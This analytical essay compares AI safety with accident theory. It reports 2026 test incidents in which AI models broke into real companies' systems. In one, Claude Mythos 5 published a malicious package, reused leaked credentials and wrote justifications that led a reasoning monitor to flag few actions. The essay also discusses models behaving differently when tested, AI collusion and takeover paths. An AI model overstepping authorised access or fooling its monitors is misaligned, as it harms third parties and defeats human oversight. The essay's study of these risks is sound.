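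As at Chernobyl, a test triggered the incidents, and the testers had deliberately removed the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. Katie Moussouris, who founded a security company, told Osmonbekov (2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*) that she was taken aback by this and by how long the companies took to notice. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January, but the company started looking for cases only in July, after OpenAI had reported a break-in by its own models.

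Other companies' tests went wrong in similar ways. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed Irregular's misconfiguration for giving the model Muse Spark internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July but did not think it had to tell the public. Google confirmed it only in September. Although the companies compete, they had all come to depend on the same tester, so a single weakness could affect several of them at once.

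On Perrow's chart, though, these incidents belong with complex interactions and *loose* coupling. At Chernobyl, the power surged within seconds of the operator pressing the button. Anthropic's models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, so people had plenty of time to stop them. Better monitoring would probably have been enough, which fits the research on high-reliability organisations better than it fits Perrow's pessimism.

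### What the setup error does not explain

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. By September it had changed its mind. The setup error had let the models reach the internet, but Anthropic now also found two faults in the models, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that the internet it was using was simulated. It took more than 1,300 further actions to get the package published, including attempts to find money for a phone number it needed to open an email account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used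 to enter a security company's database.

To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, researchers at Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had stated that the systems were real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

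They also replayed the moment before the model committed to the plan, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the stronger evidence. It abandoned the original plan only when a line of output stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated substitute in 22 percent of replays. A misconfigured cable can explain why the model believed the target was not real, but not why it went ahead just as often once it had begun to doubt this.

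This kind of momentum is partly familiar from accident theory, because people show it too. The operators at Three Mile Island fitted new readings to their first idea of what was wrong, and pilots sometimes continue towards an airport long after they should have turned back because of the weather. Mythos 5 showed something similar. Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time if the model had taken three turns since.

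Two further cases suggest that the open connection was not essential to the behaviour. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models, by contrast, reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. If similar behaviour occurs without the setup error, fixing the setup will not remove its cause.

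A decision by Anthropic was part of that cause. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Vaughan described NASA accepting small departures in much this way, although Anthropic had far weaker warnings than Thiokol's engineers did. The accident and alignment accounts overlap because an organisation's priorities influence what its models learn to do.

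The first account of Chernobyl blamed the operators, and the later one gave more weight to the reactor and the institutions behind it. Anthropic's explanation of these incidents shifted in the opposite direction. It first blamed the arrangements and later gave more weight to the model, which had been the operator.

### A reactor has no aims

The steam at Chernobyl did not look for a way out of the building. It followed the pressure, and a stronger wall in the right place would have held it. Mythos 5 was trying to achieve something, so when one email provider turned it away it tried another. This difference undermines a common way of calculating safety. Suppose that a barrier has a 1 percent chance of giving way when something tests it. A physical process that tests it once gets through 1 percent of the time. An agent that makes 300 independent attempts gets through with a probability of

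1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Real attempts are not fully independent, but an agent can also learn from the ones that fail.

An agent, unlike a reactor, can also defeat a safety device with a written justification for its actions. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning along with its actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it also accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. The light at Three Mile Island similarly misled the operators by showing a command instead of the state of the valve. But engineers could correct the light's one fixed fault once they knew about it, while a model can produce a new justification for each situation.

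Accident theory was not designed for investigating what a machine is trying to do. Perrow looks for parts that interact in unexpected ways, and Leveson looks for controls that fail to keep a process within limits. Leveson's approach comes closer because it covers disasters in which every part works as specified, but the processes it usually deals with don't search for gaps in the controls. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask which "motives" lay behind an AI's misbehaviour and how training produced them, questions that someone investigating a reactor would not need to ask.

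The incidents of 2026 do not show that these models had goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued anything beyond their assigned exercise, cooperated with other agents or tried to hide their actions. The evidence on whether Mythos 5 privately doubted its claim that the environment was simulated is weak. In 19 percent of the actions where the model made this claim, tools that interpret its internal activity detected signs that it believed the environment was real, but these tools can produce false explanations.

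A model that concealed its aims would be a harder case, because high-reliability organisations learn mainly from near misses. This works for equipment because a worn valve or a badly placed light behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Some models already change their behaviour when they detect a test, so a company's record of near misses could look reassuring while omitting the failures it most needed to know about.

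## Safety engineering when the first failure cannot be repaired

Organisations that run dangerous technology learn a great deal from failures and near misses. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers will be unable to do this when they need it most, because a superintelligence that turned on people would leave nobody to study what went wrong. Yudkowsky calls this moment the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers. To show how long engineers can take to find a simple answer, he gives the example of early neural networks, which passed each signal through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and makes deep networks hard to train. Researchers took decades to adopt a simpler function that works much better, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Yudkowsky thinks people could manage alignment with a hundred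 years and unlimited retries.

A try can be critical without being worrying. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. Nobody could learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that people drink anyway. Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first moment when AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. The argument then runs:

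1. At some point an AI, or a group of AIs, will be able to disempower humanity.
2. If it does so, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.
3. Whatever keeps it from trying therefore has to work the first time.
4. Developers can't learn enough from weaker AI to be confident that it will.
5. Therefore building such an AI is likely to end in disaster.

The first three steps could all be true of something quite safe. The alarming conclusion depends on the claim about how much developers can learn from weaker AI, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

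### Two spacecraft that failed

Space probes are a natural comparison because nobody can reach one to fix it after launch. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes how NASA tried to get around this by designing Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, when the battery was wearing out, NASA sent an update to change how it discharged. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. A means of repair helps only if the failure leaves it working. Developers plan to retrain or switch off an AI that misbehaves, but these remedies would be useless if the fault made the AI able and willing to resist them.

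The Mars Observer cost $813 million and went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators think that fuel and oxidizer vapour had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test a probe in a centrifuge or a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months in space. They also knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, far better than anyone knows how a neural network's aims form.

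Both of these examples are failures, but other spacecraft have succeeded on the first attempt. Both Viking landers touched down safely, and Viking 1 worked for six years although NASA had planned for only 90 days. Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes accidents but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came home. The book's online supplement does include Fermi's reactor. Carlsmith mentions the Moon landing, which succeeded because engineers had first worked in safer conditions that were similar enough to learn from.

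### What high-reliability engineers do

Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers build systems that must work the first time. Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there worked on guidance systems for nuclear missiles and on an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The instrument worked the first time, although nobody could test it in those conditions beforehand.

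Such a project starts with an exact specification. A sensor might have to give a reading every ten milliseconds, with noise below a set limit. The engineers also specify the temperatures, vibrations and radiation it must work in. They then build a mathematical model that predicts the device's performance from the properties of its parts, including their failure rates.

Suppose the specification allows 1.0 unit of noise, and the detector contributes 0.6, the amplifier 0.5 and the converter 0.3. Independent sources of noise add up as squares, so the model predicts

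√(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.3²) = √0.70 ≈ 0.84

In the laboratory, the sensor turns out to have 0.95 units of noise. It has passed the test, but the engineers should be worried, because something they don't know about is contributing

√(0.95² − 0.70) = 0.45

If the heat near the Sun triples this contribution to 1.35, the total noise will be

√(0.70 + 1.35²) ≈ 1.59

and the sensor will fail. For this reason, Byrnes says, good tests produce large amounts of data to compare with the model, not just a pass or a fail. A mismatch is the engineers' best chance of discovering something they had left out.

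Software engineers also distinguish verification, which compares the code with the specification, from validation, which compares the specification with what people need. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification, so the fault lay in the specification. Finally, the work needs careful inspection at every stage and an organisation that investigates near misses and employs people who care about details when nobody is watching.

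### A specification for an AI that runs a company

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI developers should adopt practices like these. In a 2021 post that Byrnes quotes, he called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. A year later, he proposed hundreds of pages of documentation setting out how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error to tolerate.

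Byrnes replies that nobody could write this for the kind of AI that worries him. An example would be an AI that can found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. An AI that only followed detailed instructions written in advance could not have invented one, and that kind of invention is what would make the AI valuable.

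Byrnes objects to specifying only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that a capable AI held to the letter of a list will find loopholes however long the list is, while for an AI that can reliably follow the spirit of the list, "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. This seems to underrate detailed examples, which can help explain what a general rule means, as court decisions do for laws. One of Byrnes's readers also points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots. But an AI that understands a rule may still not follow it in a situation nobody has tested, and a longer document doesn't solve that problem.

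Another reader suggests using Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from the accidents to prevent and work back to the conditions that allow them. For example, to prevent lightning from striking a machine, designers make sure it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. For AI, such a condition might be that a model can change the software that monitors it. Engineers can check for this condition without knowing the model's goals, but the methods only cover dangers that someone has thought of.

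Byrnes calls the practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time in a new setting. A specification for an AI would presumably have to describe its motives instead of its actions, and he doesn't know how to write one or test an AI against it. He and Achiam agree that AI needs this standard of engineering, but Byrnes thinks nobody is close to meeting it and that AI companies generally lack the time, the culture and even the desire to try.

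### Testing an AI that cannot seize power

Developers need such deep understanding because of distribution shift. They can safely test an AI only while it can't seize power, but they need to know how it will behave when it can. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in a passage quoted in the discussion of Barak's review. Suppose you want to know whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator, so you let him play dictator of a small town. Bob behaves well, but because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, you can't infer much from his behavior about what he would do with an army.

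Statistics can't close this gap. If an AI passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results, at 95 percent confidence, is about

3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.03 percent. But this bound assumes that people will use the AI in the same kinds of situations as those tested. If the AI could not have taken over in any of the tests, 10,000 tests provide no more evidence than ten about what it would do if it could.

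Ordinary AI already fails in this way. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. This made the tool look good in testing, but the information isn't available when a hospital needs an early prediction. People could discover the error and stop relying on the tool. Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't have that chance with a superintelligence.

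Whether a shift matters depends on the system. One of Barak's readers remarks that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that an abstract argument about gaps can't show why AI should be different. The specific reason with AI is that its chance of successfully taking power may affect what it decides to do. But that chance matters only if the AI already has some motive to take power. If training has given it a firm aversion to doing so, a better chance of success may not change its behavior.

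### Whether there is a clean break

Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier alignment methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus sees no clear reason for such a clean break between weak and strong AI, and thinks they may be assuming a sudden jump in ability, like the feared "sharp left turn". Without such a jump, safety work on each generation of AI could keep helping with the next.

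Clara Collier makes the same point in her review for Asterisk. She argues that the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot assumes AI will rise very quickly from below human ability to far above it. The book gives this assumption two sentences in its introduction and doesn't defend it. She also finds the book's use of evidence inconsistent, because it cites the strange behaviour of present models as a reason for fear but implies that studying those models can't teach developers how to control later ones. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast rise, but she didn't believe him.

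Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects AI to surpass humans at different skills at different times, and to cause increasingly large accidents long before it could kill everyone. In his version of the story, Bob first does an intern's work, then manages a team, then becomes a real mayor and later governs a province. Barak doesn't promise a good outcome, but he thinks that if it ends badly, people will have had many chances to get it right and failed each time.

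In a comment on Barak's review, Yudkowsky answers, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." His historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. French commanders expected a German attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, long enough to move up their own troops. The Germans got through faster. Although their battalions crossed the border one after another, France had no time to rebuild its defences after seeing the first.

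One of Barak's readers shows how gradual growth could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once the chance reaches 23 percent. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong. If they can make it overestimate its chance by five points, it will try on day 18, and they will learn what it wants at an 18 percent risk of losing control.

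Barak objects that there would be many copies of the AI, from several companies, and that some might be caught even if every copy judged correctly whether to try. He also expects that a tendency to scheme would develop gradually and show in earlier models. Another researcher who studies scheming at AI companies is less hopeful, because models are getting better at recognising tests and developers train away the misbehaviour they see, so the observed rate could fall to zero and look like progress. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning had this effect on a small scale.

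Paul Christiano had complained earlier, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, that Yudkowsky confuses the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about it beforehand. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he has only ever denied that people will learn *enough*. The disagreement is then about how much of what developers learn from weaker AI will still apply to stronger AI, and neither the Maginot Line nor the Moon landing can show that.

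A rough calculation shows why the degree matters. Suppose there are 50 generations of AI between now and superintelligence, and at each one there is a 1 percent chance that the alignment methods stop working. If every such failure were fatal, the chance of getting through would be

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 percent

If developers notice and repair any failure in the first 40 generations, only the last ten count, and the chance is

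0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent

Barak is right that early failures are survivable and useful, but the last steps still have to go well on the first attempt, as Yudkowsky argues. The result depends mostly on the 1 percent figure, which is a guess, and on whether developers notice the early failures.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way to keep that figure low. Developers would train an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take an expert a year. That AI would then build and check a successor for two-year tasks, and so on, so that each AI only has to align one slightly more capable than itself. A reader objects that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, where people can check the code. Nobody knows how to check alignment research in the same way. If the first AI in the chain has learned to produce research that merely looks convincing,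 its successors may inherit the fault.

### Many AI systems watching one another

Engineers of high-reliability systems rarely depend on a single part, and some people hope that having many AI systems can protect us in the same way. One of Byrnes's readers, who builds reliable computer networks, says that if 99.9 percent of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, engineers know how to make a reliable whole out of these slightly unreliable parts. Kraus adds that billions of capable AI agents could exist before the first superintelligence, which might struggle to defeat them all.

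Redundancy works only if the parts fail independently. Copies of one model share its faults, much as Challenger's two rubber rings both stiffened in the cold. AIs can also agree to fail together, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to cooperate with one another and exclude people.

Carlsmith describes three ways AIs could take over. First, a single AI might be strong enough to do it alone. He thinks people can prevent this, and should try, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. Second, if people need AIs to restrain other AIs, those AIs might be able to take over by coordinating. Developers could try to keep them from communicating privately, though he doubts this would stop very capable ones. Third, AIs could disempower people without any agreement if many of them grabbed power at about the same time. A war might give them all the opportunity at once, or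 one AI's attempt might encourage others. If the attempts came six months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with each in turn.

Redundancy can therefore delay, and perhaps prevent, the first critical try by a single AI, but it is less effective against a critical try by all the AIs together.

### How flying became safe

Commercial aviation had many chances to learn. The statistician Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra found that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of about 39, roughly halving each decade.

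The aviation industry learned from the failures of the Comet, the first jet airliner. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. The manufacturer had tested a section of the cabin through more than 16,000 pressure cycles. But the test conditions differed from those of use, because the manufacturer had first subjected the section to much higher pressure, which made its metal more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft that flew. Investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split, which helped later designers learn what to avoid.

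Aircraft manufacturers learn from crashes, but they also estimate the risk of failure in advance. Regulators expect any single kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so manufacturers can't confirm the rate by flying. They calculate it from tests of parts and an understanding of how the parts work together, as Byrnes describes.

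AI meets some of the conditions that made this progress possible.

| Condition in aviation | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The industry survives a crash and can respond | Yes for present AI, no for an AI that has taken over |
| Tens of millions of similar flights a year | Yes for short conversations, much less for long independent work |
| Investigators can find the cause | In part |
| Aircraft behave the same way in tests and in service | Not reliably |
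| Authorities can ground every aircraft of one type | Only if the company controls all the copies |

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers could find the cause of a disaster even if they survived it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they compare AI companies to OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan* took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Sensors on the hull registered a permanent change in July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people on board. Engineers could examine the wreckage and work out what had happened, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that experts sent back to the week before an AI disaster still wouldn't know what the AI had been thinking.

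The OceanGate comparison fits AI less well than its proponents suggest. Experts had warned the company years before its submersible imploded, and it fired the director who refused to approve the dives, so the failure was largely due to management. AI investigators also have an advantage over crash investigators, who cannot replay a crash. Anthropic could replay Claude Mythos 5's break-in with different evidence.

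The speed of change is a greater problem. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects passengers on millions of later flights. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and each time they have to find out which old lessons still apply.

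## How governments and industries respond after a disaster

Engineers may learn the right lesson from an accident, but little changes unless governments, companies or customers insist on it. Some people expect an AI disaster to create that pressure, and they base this expectation on Chernobyl. They think an accident that frightened everyone without ending civilisation would turn the public against AI and force governments to control it.

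According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in February 2026 that the head of an AI company had told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate AI. In March, The Economist's *An AI disaster is getting ever closer* (2026) reported that AI bosses privately worry about a "Chernobyl moment". Neither Russell nor The Economist named an executive, so outsiders can't tell how many hold this view.

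It may seem odd that an executive would see anything good in such a disaster. Russell's explanation, quoted by Fortune (February 2026), is that the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. The forecast then runs:

1. Competition prevents any one company from slowing down.
2. A severe but survivable disaster would frighten the public.
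3. Governments would respond with strict rules for every company.
4. The rules would make a worse disaster less likely.

Other people fear that a disaster would end the use of the technology. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, quoted by Tangermann in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, compares AI with airships, which lost the public's interest after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. But people who rely on AI every day may have no replacement for it, whereas airship travellers could switch to aeroplanes.

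### The dead and the disputed dead

The explosion at Chernobyl killed two workers, and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness by the end of July 1986. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that doctors later diagnosed about 20,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been 18 or younger at the time. A United Nations scientific committee attributes roughly 5,000 of these to radiation, with a range of 1,400 to 10,000 (7 to 50 percent of the cases). Thyroid cancer is usually curable, and 15 of the patients diagnosed by 2005 died of it.

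Estimates of other cancer deaths vary enormously. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Chernobyl and the price of nuclear hubris*, the historian Paul Josephson gives a range of 5,000 to 50,000. Researchers usually get such figures by multiplying a tiny risk by a huge number of people. About 6.4 million people in contaminated areas received an average of 0.009 sieverts, the unit of radiation dose, over twenty years. That is less than a fifth of what they received from natural sources. A common rule of thumb is that each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. This gives

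6.4 million × 0.009 × 0.05 ≈ 2,900 deaths

The total is higher if it includes people in the rest of Europe, who received even smaller doses. No survey could confirm it, because more than a million of those 6.4 million people would be expected to die of cancer anyway. The rule is also uncertain at such low doses. *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet DACH, notes that the evidence of harm is ambiguous below about 0.1 sieverts, which is more than ten times the average dose here.

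The response also did harm. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people from the surrounding area within three weeks and resettled another 220,000 in later years. The resettlement was traumatic and did little to reduce doses that were already low. Some doctors elsewhere in Europe advised pregnant women to have abortions, although the radiation was far too weak to cause birth defects.

### New rules and lost trust

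Governments acted quickly on the most obvious failures. The Soviet authorities had waited 36 hours to tell local residents about the accident, and Swedish instruments detected the radiation before the Soviet government acknowledged it. In September 1986, governments agreed to notify one another of accidents that could affect other countries, and to help in an emergency. Hinderstein adds that plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to review one another's work and share what they learned. Engineers also designed new reactors with cooling that relies on gravity or natural circulation, so it doesn't depend on an operator acting correctly.

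Chernobyl turned many people against nuclear power in general. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent, according to Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. A 1987 referendum in Italy led to the closure of the country's reactors, although they did not share Chernobyl's design. In Sweden, the effect of fallout on voting is unusually easy to isolate because the weather determined where the fallout landed. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, found that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. The party entered parliament in 1988.

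Ukraine, which suffered far more, kept its reactors. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* attributes the size of Ukraine's anti-nuclear protests in 1989 partly to anger at Soviet rule. After independence the country badly needed electricity, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to the plant seem less affected by the memory of the disaster. Dependence on a technology can evidently outweigh fear of it, which is a reason to doubt that an AI disaster would have the same effect everywhere.

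### How much of the decline was Chernobyl's doing

The world had 363 working reactors in 1985, and 294 of them were in democracies. Makarin and colleagues compare how fast the number grew before and after the accident in 34 countries. Their simplest estimate is that each country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year afterwards. Over 38 years this comes to

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

Almost all of the shortfall is in democracies. The estimate is not very stable. When Makarin and colleagues also account for national income, the annual figure rises to 0.683, which would mean about 880 missing reactors. The method also attributes to Chernobyl anything else that slowed construction after 1986.

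American demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, fast enough to double in ten years. Growth then slowed to between 2 and 3 percent, which meant doubling would take about 28 years, so utilities cancelled dozens of reactors they no longer needed. They ordered no new ones after 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Makarin and colleagues point out that the number of American reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island and stopped only after Chernobyl. This is weaker evidence of Chernobyl's effect than it looks, because reactors often took ten years or more to build. Those that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered long before 1979. If utilities stopped ordering reactors after Three Mile Island, the total would have stopped growing about a decade later, in the late 1980s, with or without Chernobyl.

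Cost was another reason for the decline, but it is hard to separate from politics. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, while coal plants did not. Opposition may therefore have made reactors more expensive, which then gave people another reason to oppose them. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one factor, which seems right. In the United States, Chernobyl probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the decline, though its effect in Italy was much more direct.

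Companies that competed with nuclear power also made use of the accident. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel firms' political donations rose by about 40 percent relative to other firms' in the first election cycle afterwards. Those donations were associated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving more speeches against nuclear power, but didn't talk more about health or clean air in general. Fear may not produce lasting rules unless an organised group stands to gain from them.

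### When the cure costs more than the accident

Power stations that burn coal and gas kept running in place of the reactors that nobody built. Using satellite data, Makarin and colleagues estimate that air pollution in the nearest city falls by more than 15 percent when a nuclear plant opens, and that each additional plant would save about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying by the missing reactors gives

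389 × 816,000 ≈ 317 million life years

The paper warns against taking this number literally. Its pollution data start in 2001, and it could not estimate how many meltdowns the world avoided by having fewer reactors. The calculation also counts the full benefit of each missing plant, even one that would have opened only recently.

The economist Alex Tabarrok nevertheless concludes, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), that Chernobyl killed many more people by discouraging nuclear power than by releasing radiation. If the estimate of lost life years is a hundred times too high, about 3 million remain. Radiation would account for 750,000 if it caused 50,000 cancer deaths, the top of Josephson's range, and each death shortened a life by 15 years. Tabarrok's conclusion therefore holds even if the estimate is far too high, as long as Chernobyl caused a reasonable share of the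 decline.

The reaction may even have made nuclear power less safe. Democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and Makarin and colleagues find that older reactors have more accidents. Josephson, by contrast, thinks the industry still has too much faith in its technology, and criticises the Trump administration for cutting safety oversight to speed up construction.

Whether strict rules for AI would be a similar mistake depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If the world's 8.3 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, extinction would cost them 332 billion years of life. Rules that cost 317 million life years would then be worth it if they lowered the chance of extinction by

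317 million / 332 billion ≈ 0.1 percentage points

This counts only people alive today. Someone who thinks AI poses almost no risk of extinction could still see such rules as a repeat of what happened with nuclear power, while Yudkowsky and Soares would think the benefits far outweighed the harms. We can't tell from the history of nuclear power which of them is right, because no reactor accident could have killed everyone.

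### Whether the warning would come in time

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a disaster would save us. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker AI, so people could easily learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

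Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity isn't great at responding to shocks." Their main example is COVID-19. Experts still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a remote chance of this should have led to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research was still largely unrestricted. The United States reacted forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

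Kraus calls the remark about shocks a "sweeping statement" that would need its own book to assess. He also thinks job losses, scams or other visible harms could lead to regulation well before superintelligence. Chernobyl counts against the idea that people ignore disasters, since it changed reactor designs, international agreements and at least one country's energy supply. But Italy's response fits the other half of Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint, because voters rejected a whole technology over faults their own reactors didn't have.

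Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence, provided that people in government had prepared for one. They argue that NASA recovered from the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew because its engineers were already close to a working spacecraft and could trace what had gone wrong. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also warns against counting on disasters to win support. She writes in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone."

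### Reactions to the break-ins of 2026

The disclosures that AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests provide a small check on these ideas. The incidents are a poor comparison to Chernobyl because nobody is known to have died in them.

The clearest reaction came from the European Commission. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, and in December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned formal investigations. These inquiries are about the break-ins, so the incidents probably prompted them. But the Commission's powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models come from the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, and they happened to take effect in August 2026. This supports the view that a shock is most useful to people who already have a response prepared.

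The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to attribute to the break-ins. It appeared on 28 July, after OpenAI had reported its break-in but before Anthropic disclosed its own. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at its launch, and Willison later gave 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. According to Notebookcheck, they wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition keeps each from slowing down. Both reasons would have applied without any break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also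 attributes the growing support for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI ability.

More proposals followed in the autumn. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws objected to the companies' rush to build very capable AI before solving alignment and safety, and called on them to agree on a shared framework for pacing their work. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and in November he proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. When he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, he said no incident had prompted the decision. The break-ins probably made such proposals easier to defend, but the reasons given for them are mostly about how fast AI is improving.

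Public hostility to the industry began before anyone disclosed a break-in. Fortune (September 2026) reports that three polling organisations found opinion turning against data centres in February and March, months before the first disclosure. By September, at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (April 2026) had already described resentment of AI as "building fast". The incidents can't have caused this hostility, although they may have added to it.

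Russell had said that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would move world leaders to act on AI safety. By December, company heads and lawmakers were openly discussing limits even though no such disaster had happened, which counts somewhat against his view. But most of these limits were still voluntary or only proposed, and the competition Russell described continued.
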